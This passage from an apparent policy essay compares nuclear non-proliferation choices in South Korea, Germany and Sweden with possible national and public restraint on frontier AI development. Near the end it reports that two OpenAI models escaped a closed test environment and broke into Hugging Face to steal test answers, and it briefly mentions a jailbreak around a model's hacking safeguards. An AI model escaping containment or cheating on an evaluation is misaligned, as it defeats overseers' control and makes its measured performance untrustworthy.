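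The same surveys contain better evidence for the security view. In 2024, 51 per cent of the opponents said they would support a bomb if the United States abandoned its commitment, for example by withdrawing its ground troops. If they meant it, total support would become

34 + (0.51 × 53) ≈ 61 per cent

A majority against the bomb would become a majority for it, with no change in the country's trade or treaty commitments. In the second survey, respondents also became more favourable to a bomb if Japan acquired one first, possibly more than if American troops left. People are bad at predicting their own reactions to a crisis, but these answers are hard to reconcile with a firm belief that South Korea should never have nuclear weapons.

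Younger South Koreans may be closer to that belief. CSIS's *Why Young South Koreans Are Cooling on the Bomb* argues that they associate nuclear weapons with North Korea's isolation, which clashes with their view of themselves as "proudly global". This resembles what Rublee calls persuasion, but the Asan poll found 80 per cent support for the bomb, so the young opponents are a minority of the population.

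### How far Seoul's policy has moved

President Lee Jae Myung rejects a South Korean bomb. At a press conference on 8 June 2026, he said "we cannot pursue nuclear armament ourselves" and warned of a domino effect in the region (Space War, *South Korea should not give up on North's denuclearisation*). He wants North Korea to stop its nuclear work instead, then reduce its arsenal and finally dismantle it. He took this plan to the United Nations in September (The Korea Times, *President Lee plans to call for phased denuclearization of N. Korea*, 2026).

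Lee's stated reason is close to Paul's argument about provoking neighbours, though Lee may have other reasons. His predecessor, Yoon Suk Yeol, was more open to a national bomb, but South Korea stayed non-nuclear under him too.

South Korea's latent nuclear capability is still likely to grow. At the October 2025 summit in Gyeongju, Trump endorsed South Korean nuclear-powered submarines and promised support for civil uranium enrichment and the reprocessing of spent fuel. Hersman says these capabilities fall far short of a usable arsenal, and warns that the plants would be tempting targets for North Korea. But the capabilities could help a later South Korean president build a bomb more quickly.

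This change fits the coercion account fairly well, because Seoul's plans expanded when Washington relaxed its limits. A country with a large reactor industry also has commercial reasons to make its own fuel, so the agreement is weak evidence that Lee wants a weapons option. American tolerance may stop at submarines and fuel. The Korea Times' *Majority of Americans support S. Korea's nuclear-powered submarine project* (2026) reports a survey of 1,207 American adults by the Korea Economic Institute of America and YouGov, in which 58 per cent supported the submarines but 71 per cent opposed South Korean nuclear weapons.

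### Germany turns to France and Britain

Germans have similar doubts about the United States but far less interest in a national bomb. *No, Germany is not getting the Bomb. Why should it?* (Rombach, 2025) cites a 2025 YouGov poll in which 49 per cent opposed a German nuclear weapons programme and 34 per cent supported it, and another poll in which 72 per cent were opposed. Rombach gives neither the sample sizes nor the exact questions, so the 23-point difference in opposition is hard to interpret. In the second poll, 44 per cent of those aged 18 to 24 supported a German bomb, while 91 per cent of those aged 45 to 54 opposed one. If this age gap is real and lasts as the younger group ages, German opposition may be less secure than it looks.

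Chancellor Friedrich Merz also opposes a German bomb, but early in 2026 he confirmed that Germany was holding exploratory talks on nuclear deterrence with France and Britain, as de Weck, Ricken and colleagues (2026) report in *Franco-German Cooperation on Nuclear Deterrence Needs to Start Now*. This was a change in policy, since his predecessors Angela Merkel and Olaf Scholz had both declined French offers of such a dialogue. Their poll with the firm Forsa found that 75 per cent of Germans supported nuclear talks with France in December 2025, up from 54 per cent in March. That is a large rise in nine months, although agreeing to talks commits nobody to much.

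On 2 March 2026 the two governments went further in their *Joint declaration of President Macron and Chancellor Merz* (2026), setting up a nuclear steering group and agreeing that German conventional forces would take part in French nuclear exercises. Under President Emmanuel Macron's new policy of "forward" deterrence, participating countries can temporarily host French nuclear-capable aircraft. By late May nine countries had joined, including Germany, Sweden and Britain, according to an AFP report carried by Space War.

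German policy therefore changed when American protection became less certain, as the security view predicts, but Germany turned to a second protector. Security scholars can explain this too, since a state with access to French and British protection has less need of its own weapon. Rombach adds that Russia would try to stop a German programme before it succeeded, much as Israel attacked Iran's. This is Debs and Monteiro's preventive-war argument.

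Germany faces unusually high legal barriers to building nuclear weapons. West Germany promised in 1954 not to produce them, and Germany renounced them again in the 1990 treaty that allowed reunification. Rombach argues that a programme would also require a constitutional amendment, which needs a two-thirds majority in a parliament where most parties would refuse. But law alone probably does not explain German restraint, because Chancellor Konrad Adenauer regarded the 1954 promise as temporary and his government explored acquiring a bomb despite it.

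Rombach puts more weight on identity. Germany sees itself as a country that upholds international rules, and the Greens grew out of the protests against nuclear power and weapons in the 1970s and 1980s. Anti-nuclear feeling also helped to close the country's last power reactors in 2023. Germany still has enrichment expertise through the company Urenco, but it has no domestic source of plutonium, which would be odd if the government wanted to keep its options open. Marina Henke of the Hertie School (2025) summarises research showing that German leaders used their latent nuclear capability to gain influence in NATO three times during the Cold War. The rejection of hedging that Rombach describes is therefore fairly recent.

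Rombach expects even hedging to put Germany at risk of sanctions, which gives German leaders a commercial reason to avoid it. De Weck and colleagues, by contrast, think that relying on the American umbrella exposes Germany to economic pressure from Washington, and that European deterrence would reduce the danger. An exporting country can therefore oppose a national bomb and still have commercial reasons to change its nuclear policy.

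### Sweden accepts other countries' nuclear weapons

Before 2024 Sweden relied on many separate agreements with other countries and organisations, according to ICDS's *Small States Series. Sweden in Turbulent Times* (2026). Joining NATO gave it a formal promise of collective defence, backed by American nuclear weapons. At a seminar in Stockholm that June, NATO's director of nuclear policy, Jim Stokes, said the government needed to explain this to the public, according to Breaking Defense's *Sweden eyes Franco-British nuclear weapons cooperation* (2026).

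Since then, Sweden has debated which foreign nuclear weapons to rely on and what it should do to support them. In January 2026 Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson called the French arsenal "uniquely French" but noted that France was willing to discuss it with others (Barone, *Sweden opens historic nuclear dialogue with France (between lights and shadows)*, 2026). The two countries held their first nuclear steering group meeting on 23 April (Swedish Prime Minister's Office, *Sweden and France held a meeting in the Nuclear Steering Group*, 2026). Swedish television reported that the cooperation could include exercises and the protection of French aircraft (as summarised in BB.LV, *Paris and Stockholm Discuss the Role of Nuclear Weapons in European Security*, 2026). In October Sweden sent Gripen fighters to NATO's annual nuclear exercise (Regeringskansliet, *Sverige deltar i Steadfast Noon*, 2026).

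Kristersson has ruled out nuclear weapons on Swedish territory in peacetime, according to the Russian think tank PIR Center's *Nuclear Past and Present of Scandinavia*. That leaves open the possibility of hosting them in wartime, and Russia's ambassador told the state outlet Sputnik, in *Russia to Factor Possible Nuclear Weapons on Swedish Soil* (2026), that Moscow would take this possibility into account. Many Swedes seem to want a firmer limit. A July poll found that more than 60 per cent of Swedes opposed hosting foreign nuclear weapons, according to AiF's *Более 60% шведов не хотят размещения иностранного ядерного оружия в стране* (2026), although one poll reported by a Russian newspaper is weak evidence.

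Sweden joined a nuclear alliance despite its long record of disarmament diplomacy. It has kept its narrower commitment not to build its own nuclear weapons, but it has had little reason to reconsider that commitment while the United States, France and Britain all offer some protection. Sweden therefore shows that a country can quickly accept nuclear deterrence by others, but its case hardly tests the norm against acquiring the bomb.

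### What would count against each explanation

Every explanation has some support so far, mainly because no government has had to choose between a bomb and no nuclear protection.

| Position | Support so far | Event that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Economic coalition | Seoul has not acted on majority support for a bomb | An export-dependent government starts a programme although it expects heavy sanctions |
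| Norms | All three governments remain in the NPT and seek protection without leaving it | Seoul leaves the treaty as soon as Washington stops objecting |
| National identity | Germans and South Koreans have very different views of a bomb despite sharing an ally | A leader who combines fear and pride has firm control of a capable state but does not seek a bomb |
| Security | Germany and Sweden have sought French protection in addition to NATO's | South Korea loses its guarantee, finds no replacement and still does not try to build a bomb |
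| American coercion | South Korea's fuel plans grew when Washington relaxed its limits | Washington accepts a South Korean bomb and Seoul still declines to build one |

If American troops left South Korea and Seoul then started a nuclear weapons programme, both the security and coercion accounts could explain it. South Korea would have more need for a bomb, and Washington would have less protection to threaten to remove. It would be a clearer test if an American president kept the guarantee but dropped the objection to a South Korean bomb, while Japan and Europe still threatened sanctions. Continued restraint would then favour Solingen's or Rublee's explanation over the coercion account.

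Germany may face a harder choice before South Korea does. The far-right National Rally, which officially opposes sharing control of French nuclear weapons, could win France's presidential election in 2027. In South Korea, Lee's term ends in 2030, and Hersman thinks a national bomb is possible under a later president, especially if the NPT or the region's alliances break down.

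## Would trade-dependent states forgo the race for frontier AI?

In the 1970s, South Korea's dependence on exports gave its government a strong reason to abandon its nuclear weapons work. Today South Korean companies make many of the memory chips that AI systems need, so the same dependence gives the country a reason to want the AI boom to continue. This makes it hard to apply Solingen's argument to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the work of building them. Companies train these models on huge amounts of data with thousands of specialised chips, then sell access to them.

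### What would count as restraint

National AI restraint is a state's choice to forgo, slow or cap frontier AI development that it could otherwise carry out or host. Like nuclear renunciation, it requires capability, so a country without advanced chips, money or skilled researchers cannot exercise it.

Cost alone puts frontier AI out of reach for many governments. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus, which needs about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces, costs about $41 billion. Hosting a foreign company's campus is easier, because the company can bring the money, chips and staff if the country offers land and electricity. A government that could attract such a campus but turned it down to keep frontier training off its territory would show restraint, even if it had no AI company of its own.

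Some policies only look like restraint. A country may buy AI services instead of training frontier models only because buying is cheaper. A law on how employers may use AI does not limit development. If a supplier refuses to sell a state any chips, the state has lost capability without choosing to. But a state that accepts an offer of chips on condition that it trains no frontier models is exercising restraint, though possibly under pressure, as in South Korea in 1975.

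AI restraint is also harder to observe than nuclear restraint because the frontier keeps advancing. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* uses a definition of frontier models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". A state that built a bomb in 1964 still has one unless it dismantled it, but a country that had a leading AI model two years ago and has done nothing since has fallen behind the frontier without deciding to. The best evidence of restraint would be a cancelled project, a refused building permit or a legal limit on training, along with records showing why the government acted.

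### Solingen's premises, one at a time

| Question | Nuclear ambiguity since the 1970s | Frontier AI in 2026 | Does the premise carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains from pursuing it? | Nuclear agencies, state industry and nationalist politicians | AI companies, chip exporters, investors and data centre builders | No, because many of the winners depend on world markets |
| Who pays? | Taxpayers, and firms that lose foreign markets | Mostly private investors, and borrowers if interest rates rise | Only where the state pays for a national model |
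| What does pursuit do to market access? | The state loses some access to capital, technology and markets | The country attracts capital and earns export revenue | No, unless suppliers attach conditions |
| Which domestic groups does it strengthen? | Opponents of economic opening | Technology firms, banks and exporters | Mostly reversed |

The reversal is clearest in finance. Solingen put large banks, exporters and people with mobile capital at the centre of outward-looking coalitions, and these groups now pay for much of the AI boom. Van Nieuwerburgh reports that five technology companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) made more than $400 billion of capital investments in 2025, up from about $97 billion in 2020. He cites projections of more than $800 billion for 2026, which would exceed the companies' combined operating cash flow for the first time. The companies therefore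 rely increasingly on banks, private credit funds and property investors, all of whom lose money if construction stops and the data centres stand empty.

Many of the gains go to other countries. The economist Jason Furman puts American spending on data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2½ per cent of GDP. But Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, estimates that the buildout alone has raised US GDP by only about 0.3 per cent, because most of the investment goes on imports. By the third quarter of 2026, spending was 1.3 per cent of GDP above its earlier trend, and Furman assumes that 75 per cent of this extra spending went abroad:

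1.3 × 0.75 ≈ 1 per cent of GDP

His figures imply a US economy of about $34 trillion, so foreign suppliers are earning over $300 billion a year more than if spending had stayed on trend.

South Korea is well placed to receive some of that money. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), finds that prices have risen for direct inputs to data centres, such as memory chips. A South Korean chipmaker profits from this whether or not its own country trains a frontier model. It therefore has a strong interest in opposing a worldwide slowdown, but no obvious reason to demand a national frontier programme. Solingen's theory would count such a firm as a supporter of nuclear restraint, but on AI the firm would probably help fund the race without taking part in it.

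The boom also has losers. Private investment in everything except computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8 per cent of US GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 per cent, according to Furman. Factory construction fell by 22 per cent in a year. AI did not necessarily cause all of this, but Furman expects the extra demand from AI to raise interest rates and hold back sectors such as housing. Builders and manufacturers could in principle unite against the AI companies, but their losses are spread thinly and have several causes, which makes it harder to organise.

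Furman's model also suggests that the United States could afford to stop. If the data centre boom ended and the related stock market gains disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower the next year and a quarter of a point lower the year after. This estimate leaves out any productivity gains from AI, so the loss could be larger. It would also fall heavily on a few powerful firms. Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American listed companies since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022. Solingen's theory concerns the interests of a government's supporters, and those seven companies have far more reason to fight a slowdown than the average citizen has to support one.

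### The United States and China fall outside the theory

Solingen's argument covers only second-tier states. If the same limit applies to AI, the argument does not cover the United States or China, whose companies lead the race.

Economic pressure encouraged nuclear restraint because undecided states needed markets and technology that others controlled. Nobody has comparable control over what the United States needs for frontier AI. It relies on imported equipment, which gives foreign suppliers some leverage in theory, but they would have to give up their own sales to use it.

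China's recent behaviour also shows that protectionism can slow AI development. Graylin and Rosenwasser's *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026) reports that when Washington approved limited exports of the H200, an advanced AI chip, Beijing discouraged Chinese laboratories from buying it. The H200 was better than the chips China could make, but the government wanted laboratories to buy from Chinese producers. Graylin and Rosenwasser take this as the clearest sign that China is not in an all-out sprint for more capable AI.

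That may be true, but the decision looks more like industrial policy than restraint. China accepted slower progress in the short term and may get a chip industry that foreigners cannot cut off. The decision still reverses the pattern in Solingen's nuclear cases, where protected industries tended to support nuclear programmes. Here a government held back its own AI companies to help a protected industry.

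### The American order of June 2026

The nuclear mechanism depended on laws that made trade conditional on safeguards. In 2026 both the United States and China moved to control foreign access to AI, but neither made access conditional on the recipient country's restraint.

The American case began in April, when the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities. A presidential order on 2 June told agencies to develop a voluntary framework for testing frontier models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, according to the Center for American Progress. But on 12 June the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that officials cited a possible "jailbreak", a way around the models' safeguards against hacking.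 They say the directive was the first US export control applied to an AI model instead of the chips used to train it.

The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees (Cody, 2026, *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. An administration official blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the vulnerabilities (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards. Cody thinks the restriction was hard to sustain because users could get comparable capabilities elsewhere.

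Later that June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress calls the result a licensing system in practice. The administration finished its voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. In October it was still unclear whether the framework prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

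The June order delayed access to finished models but did not stop anyone from building new ones, so it was not AI restraint by the United States, and it gave other states no reason to hold back. Under the American nuclear laws of the 1970s, a foreign government could keep its access by accepting safeguards. In June 2026, access depended on the user's nationality and returned only after Anthropic changed its own safeguards. Even if South Korea had promised never to train a frontier model, its citizens would still have been cut off, and its government would have learned only that it needed a supplier Washington could not control.

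### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. MOFCOM's official notice, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), shows that 23 concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. The ministries took comments until 15 November. Until the revised list takes effect, exporters must register before selling a listed technology abroad or licensing its use there, stating the recipient, destination country and purpose.

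The draft is narrower than it looks from the total. According to Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), the commerce ministry's spokesperson said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. China would ban the export of AI technology for generating malicious code and restrict the export of AI tools that search for software vulnerabilities. Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers would count as an export, but letting foreigners use it through an app or an API (a connection between their software and the company's servers) would not. The rules also exempt technology already public through open-source release or academic papers.

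The ministry gave preventing misuse as one of its main reasons for the draft, while AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) presents it as a move in China's competition with Washington. Both motives are plausible. Within ten days, state media reported that the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek and MiniMax could take their models abroad (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). A column in Singapore's Straits Times, *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), concluded that Beijing was making clear it could stop the flow of its models, though it was not doing so.

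One provision comes closer to the nuclear bargain because it links access to membership of an international body, much as the NPT does for civil nuclear trade. The spokesperson promised easier exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization for building capacity, sharing technology or writing common rules. But the NPT required its non-nuclear members to forgo nuclear weapons, whereas the Chinese provision is meant to help members do more with AI. It could encourage restraint only if the organisation later adopted limits on frontier development and made better access depend on them.

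### What Singapore, the Emirates and Japan have done

Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Singapore's national AI model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think both build on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen is open-weight, meaning Alibaba publishes the numerical values that make the models work, so anyone can download and adapt them.

This is adoption without frontier training, and it is usually far cheaper than building a leading model. It does not show that either government has renounced anything, because a state can adapt a foreign model and still invite companies to train frontier models on its territory, or keep its researchers together in case it later decides to compete. In nuclear terms, this is closer to latent capability or hedging than to renunciation.

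After the American order, the private Tokyo company Sakana released a model called Fugu Ultra, which it advertised as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". The Chinese company Z.ai had released an open model the day after the order, and Rio de Janeiro's city government published one based on Qwen a day after that. Graylin and Rosenwasser treat these announcements as responses to Washington, but the order can have affected only their timing and advertising, because nobody plans and trains a competitive model in a few days. The developers had already decided to build the models, and the order gave them a sales argument.

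Customers were already moving towards Chinese models. On OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, Chinese open-weight models grew from less than 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. OpenRouter is only one platform, and its users probably care more about price than a bank or ministry would. But its figures show that many customers will use a Chinese model if it suits them.

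Several American commentators expect more of this. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* warns that broad or unpredictable restrictions may push allies to build their own capacity. War on the Rocks has published a similar argument about users moving to Chinese technology. A trade-dependent state that doubts it can rely on American AI can look for a second supplier, just as Germany has looked for a second nuclear protector. Doing so might keep the state out of the race, although it would not be restraint.

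### How market access could encourage restraint

The theory could still work for mid-sized states that rely on foreign chips and cloud computing. Suppose the main suppliers promised reliable access to any country that agreed not to train models above a certain size and let inspectors check its data centres. Banks, hospitals and exporters that use AI every day would then have a reason to oppose a national frontier programme, because it could cut off their supply. Importers of advanced computers once had a similar reason to care about nuclear safeguards.

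A national programme might also attract the supporters Solingen would expect. If the state pays for it, it needs a new technical bureaucracy, and politicians can present it as proof of national independence. A finance ministry could reasonably ask why taxpayers should spend tens of billions of dollars on something local firms can rent. This half of Solingen's argument does not depend on foreign penalties, and it applies best to countries where private investors are unwilling to pay.

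The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe has made a related proposal, "Chips for Peace", in which the United States and its allies would regulate AI supply chains to promote safe development (Frazier, O'Keefe and Patja 2024, *Cullen O'Keefe on "Chips for Peace"*). One way to do this would be to make chip sales conditional on a training limit.

The bargain works only if complying protects a country's access. Let V be the value of the foreign chips and services compared with what the country could get elsewhere, and let N be the value of its own frontier programme after paying for it. If p is the chance that the supplier cuts the country off even though it complied, then a government that cares only about these gains accepts the limit when

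(1 − p) × V > N

With made-up values of 100 for V and 60 for N, the government accepts only if it thinks the risk of being cut off is below 40 per cent. Orders like the one in June 2026 raise its estimate of that risk, even if they last only three weeks. Gerzhoy argued that a patron that threatens to abandon an ally faces the same problem.

Suppliers would also have to cooperate. The Nuclear Suppliers Group coordinated export conditions in the 1970s, but China now gives away open models without asking for any restraint in return. These models make American services less valuable to a mid-sized state, which weakens its incentive to accept limits in exchange for them. But they also make an expensive national model less worthwhile, so their overall effect is hard to predict.

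Chips are a better basis for such conditions than models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam 2026) points out that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. A downloaded model lets a country use AI, but training a new frontier model still takes a large number of advanced chips.

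Graylin and Rosenwasser are sceptical of chip controls too. They argue that three years of American restrictions narrowed China's gap with the United States, partly by forcing Chinese companies to develop cheaper methods and their own supplies. This is a serious warning about using chip controls against China, but it applies less to Singapore or Switzerland, which could not easily build a whole chip industry in response. It also concerns outright denial of chips, whereas the suppliers in this proposal would offer them to any state that accepted the limit.

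### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House, a London think tank, argued in 2023 that the nuclear governance model would not work for AI. *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* (McNamara, 2024) cites them for the view that nuclear parallels distract from more realistic dangers, such as failures in AI systems that run national infrastructure. If they are right, restraint in frontier AI may be the wrong goal, and governments should concentrate on how people use AI.

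McNamara thinks the comparison is useful as a warning about unchecked competition, but he notes several differences. Private companies develop most AI, whereas governments build and guard nuclear weapons. AI could also bring benefits across the whole economy, and much of it is fairly easy to copy once someone has paid for the first version.

Private ownership is a serious problem for applying Solingen's argument to AI. Menem's government could shrink Argentina's nuclear programme by cutting its budget and putting a new official in charge. A government doesn't control a private AI company's budget, so it has to pass a law or refuse a permit to restrain the company. The company can threaten to move its jobs and investment abroad, which Argentina's nuclear agency could not do.

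The wide benefits of AI seem a weaker objection, because nuclear technology had civilian benefits too. The NPT confirmed members' right to reactors while forbidding them to build bombs. An AI agreement could try to copy this by allowing every use of AI and limiting only frontier training.

The line would be harder to draw for AI, however. A country can generate nuclear power without building a bomb, and inspectors can check whether the fuel is still at the power station. A frontier AI model is both the commercial product and the possible source of danger, so a country that gives up frontier training also gives up making the best version of the product. Graylin and Rosenwasser make the related point that a commercial AI model "is not enriched uranium", because hundreds of millions of people already depend on it.

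A country that can easily copy and adapt someone else's model has less need for its own frontier programme, but easy copying also means that one leading developer can undo many governments' restraint by publishing a model. A trade-dependent state is most likely to stay out of the race if it can count on renting or downloading nearly the best models from countries that stay in it. If it rents them instead of building its own, it also gives the leading companies more money to spend on the next model.

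## Could public opinion, civil society and national identity restrain frontier AI?

Commercial interests mostly favour the AI race, so restraint may have to start with people who do not profit from it. Sweden's opponents of the bomb had little economic power, but they won over the public and made it harder for the government to build one. Governments do not always follow public opinion. Swiss voters rejected a ban on nuclear weapons, but their government renounced them anyway. Most South Koreans say they want a bomb, but their government has not built one. In Sweden, public concern affected policy only after several further steps.

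| Step | In Sweden | What would be comparable for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Concern | Most people came to oppose a Swedish bomb | Most voters want slower development and care enough to vote on it |
| Organisation | Women's groups, churches and unions campaigned | Groups campaign against frontier training itself |
| A split in the governing party | The Social Democrats disagreed among themselves | A leader risks losing part of the party over AI |
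| Delay | The government put off its decision | A pause lasts long enough to change the politics or cost of resuming |
| Binding decision | Parliament stopped the funding, and Sweden joined the NPT | A law or treaty limits training |

Most of the evidence on these steps comes from the United States. Restraint would also matter most there, because many of the leading AI companies are American.

### Concern: what the polls asked

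In September 2026, the AP-NORC Center interviewed 2,140 American adults. Of these, 64 per cent said AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8 per cent said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Democrats were more likely to say it was developing too quickly (76 per cent), but a majority of Republicans (54 per cent) agreed.

Far fewer Americans want AI companies to stop development than want them to meet safety standards. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave respondents four options for what American AI companies should do. Thirty per cent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. In the Quinnipiac poll,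 86 per cent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 per cent opposed it.

Polls about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, seem to show more support for a ban. *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports 68 per cent support for a bill that would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligence. These results do not necessarily conflict with Quinnipiac's, because a person can want to slow today's AI and ban a much more powerful kind. But some people who would prefer a slowdown probably also support a ban when asked only about a ban. The 68 per cent is therefore weak evidence that two-thirds of voters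 would accept the drawbacks of a halt.

People in many other countries are more hopeful. In 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled, more adults felt positive about AI than negative, and in 25 of them, most adults who had heard of AI expected it to improve their daily lives (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). People in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to fear more for the future, an exception Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). A separate 37-country survey found pessimism about jobs and inequality (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*).

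Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) found excitement and nervousness about AI nearly equal worldwide, and often in the same people. Someone who uses AI every day and worries about it may welcome safety rules but resist losing access to better models. Swedish voters did not face that conflict over nuclear weapons, because they did not use them in their daily lives.

### Does the issue move votes?

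American voters seem to care less about AI than these polls suggest. *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (Knox, 2026) reports that the economy was voters' main concern in NBC's exit polls at the November 2026 midterms. Super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums, supported candidates in the primaries and the general election with AI industry backing. Most of the Republicans they backed lost, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First, a group that supports regulation, called this a "crushing blow" to the industry. But Democrats won control of Congress, so many of those Republicans might have lost anyway.

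*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow 2026) reports that data centres were the main issue and that voters' anger about them helped Democrats in key races. This is compatible with the exit polls, since a voter who blames a data centre for a higher electricity bill may tell a pollster that the economy matters most. Anger about data centres is weaker evidence that anyone voted to stop companies from training better models.

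Voters who put AI first have no obvious party to support. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI and 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, a gap well within the margin of error. Another 39 per cent trusted neither. Politicians have less to fear from public concern if they do not expect to lose votes over it.

### Organisation: the employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement listing 1,171 signatories. They warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people can understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

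The signatories wanted the option of a pause, with an outside body to check that every company complied, but they did not ask any company to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the policy analyst Peter Wildeford, who had talked to many of them, as saying "they don’t want a pause." They feared that a company that slowed down alone would lose ground to less careful rivals.

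The signatories included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. The AI employees asked the government for a way to limit their own work, although they went on doing it. Such a request is unusual by nuclear standards. In Sagan's domestic politics model, scientists lobby for the weapons they know how to build, as Homi Bhabha did in India. The AI employees are more like the Swedish planners who accepted Erlander's postponement than the Swedish scientists who moved into disarmament work, because they and the planners wanted to keep a choice open.

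The letter's influence is hard to separate from that of a security breach a week earlier. OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models escaped a closed test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that this led OpenAI to pause its model training. The letter probably made it easier for executives to support limits in public, since each could see that rivals had signed.

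Amodei called for more oversight on 12 September, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within hours. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) report that the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September to police themselves, but that there were still "no new laws, no real enforcement" by early December.

### Local votes on data centres

Campaigners against data centres have a clearer target than the employees had. Some Americans voted on local data centre measures on 3 November 2026, and opponents mostly complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. A developer can address these complaints by paying for its own power supply or using less water, or it can build elsewhere. Many data centres run finished models rather than train new ones, so a town that rejects a data centre may not restrain frontier AI.

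Refusing data centres for local reasons can still have national effects if enough places do it. Delays in Sweden's civilian reactor programme pushed back the expected date of its first weapon by six years, although the engineers were not trying to stop the bomb. To restrain AI this way, opponents would have to block sites faster than companies could find others, in the United States and abroad. Local votes in one country are unlikely to achieve that, though politicians can see from the anger Chow describes that opposing a data centre can be popular.

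### The proposed ban and the charge of regulatory capture

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. Any such ban is hard to draft because one that applies only once superintelligence exists would be useless, but any list of earlier warning signs may include abilities that people already use and value.

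By November, Casar's priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. Other members of Congress have proposed regulating frontier models without banning them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three such bills. All three would give the government power to block dangerous models. The strongest, a draft called the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let a regulator limit how fast a company's models gain new capabilities, which is close to what the employees requested. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

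David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, calls Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies are shaping the rules to keep out competitors. Audits and risk assessments cost a small company roughly as much as a large one, but only the large one can easily afford them. Bolt (2026) reports in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* that Sacks has also asked why companies that want to slow down need the government's permission.

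The employees have a good answer to that question, which is that a company that stops alone may only hand its customers to a rival. The point about costs is harder to dismiss. Congress could protect small firms by applying the rules only to the most expensive models. But safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those that users can download and strip of their safeguards, and this exemption would leave those models outside the rules.

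Critics on the left distrust the companies for a different reason. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI may want a slowdown because they are spending so much money, and that the government could use existing laws instead. A company may want to save money and to reduce the danger, and a joint slowdown could do both. But if money is the main motive, the companies would probably support limits on training new models and oppose limits on selling existing ones.

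In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Executives who ask for regulation may therefore persuade fewer voters than Sweden's churches did, since the churches had no commercial interest in nuclear weapons.

### No split in the governing party so far

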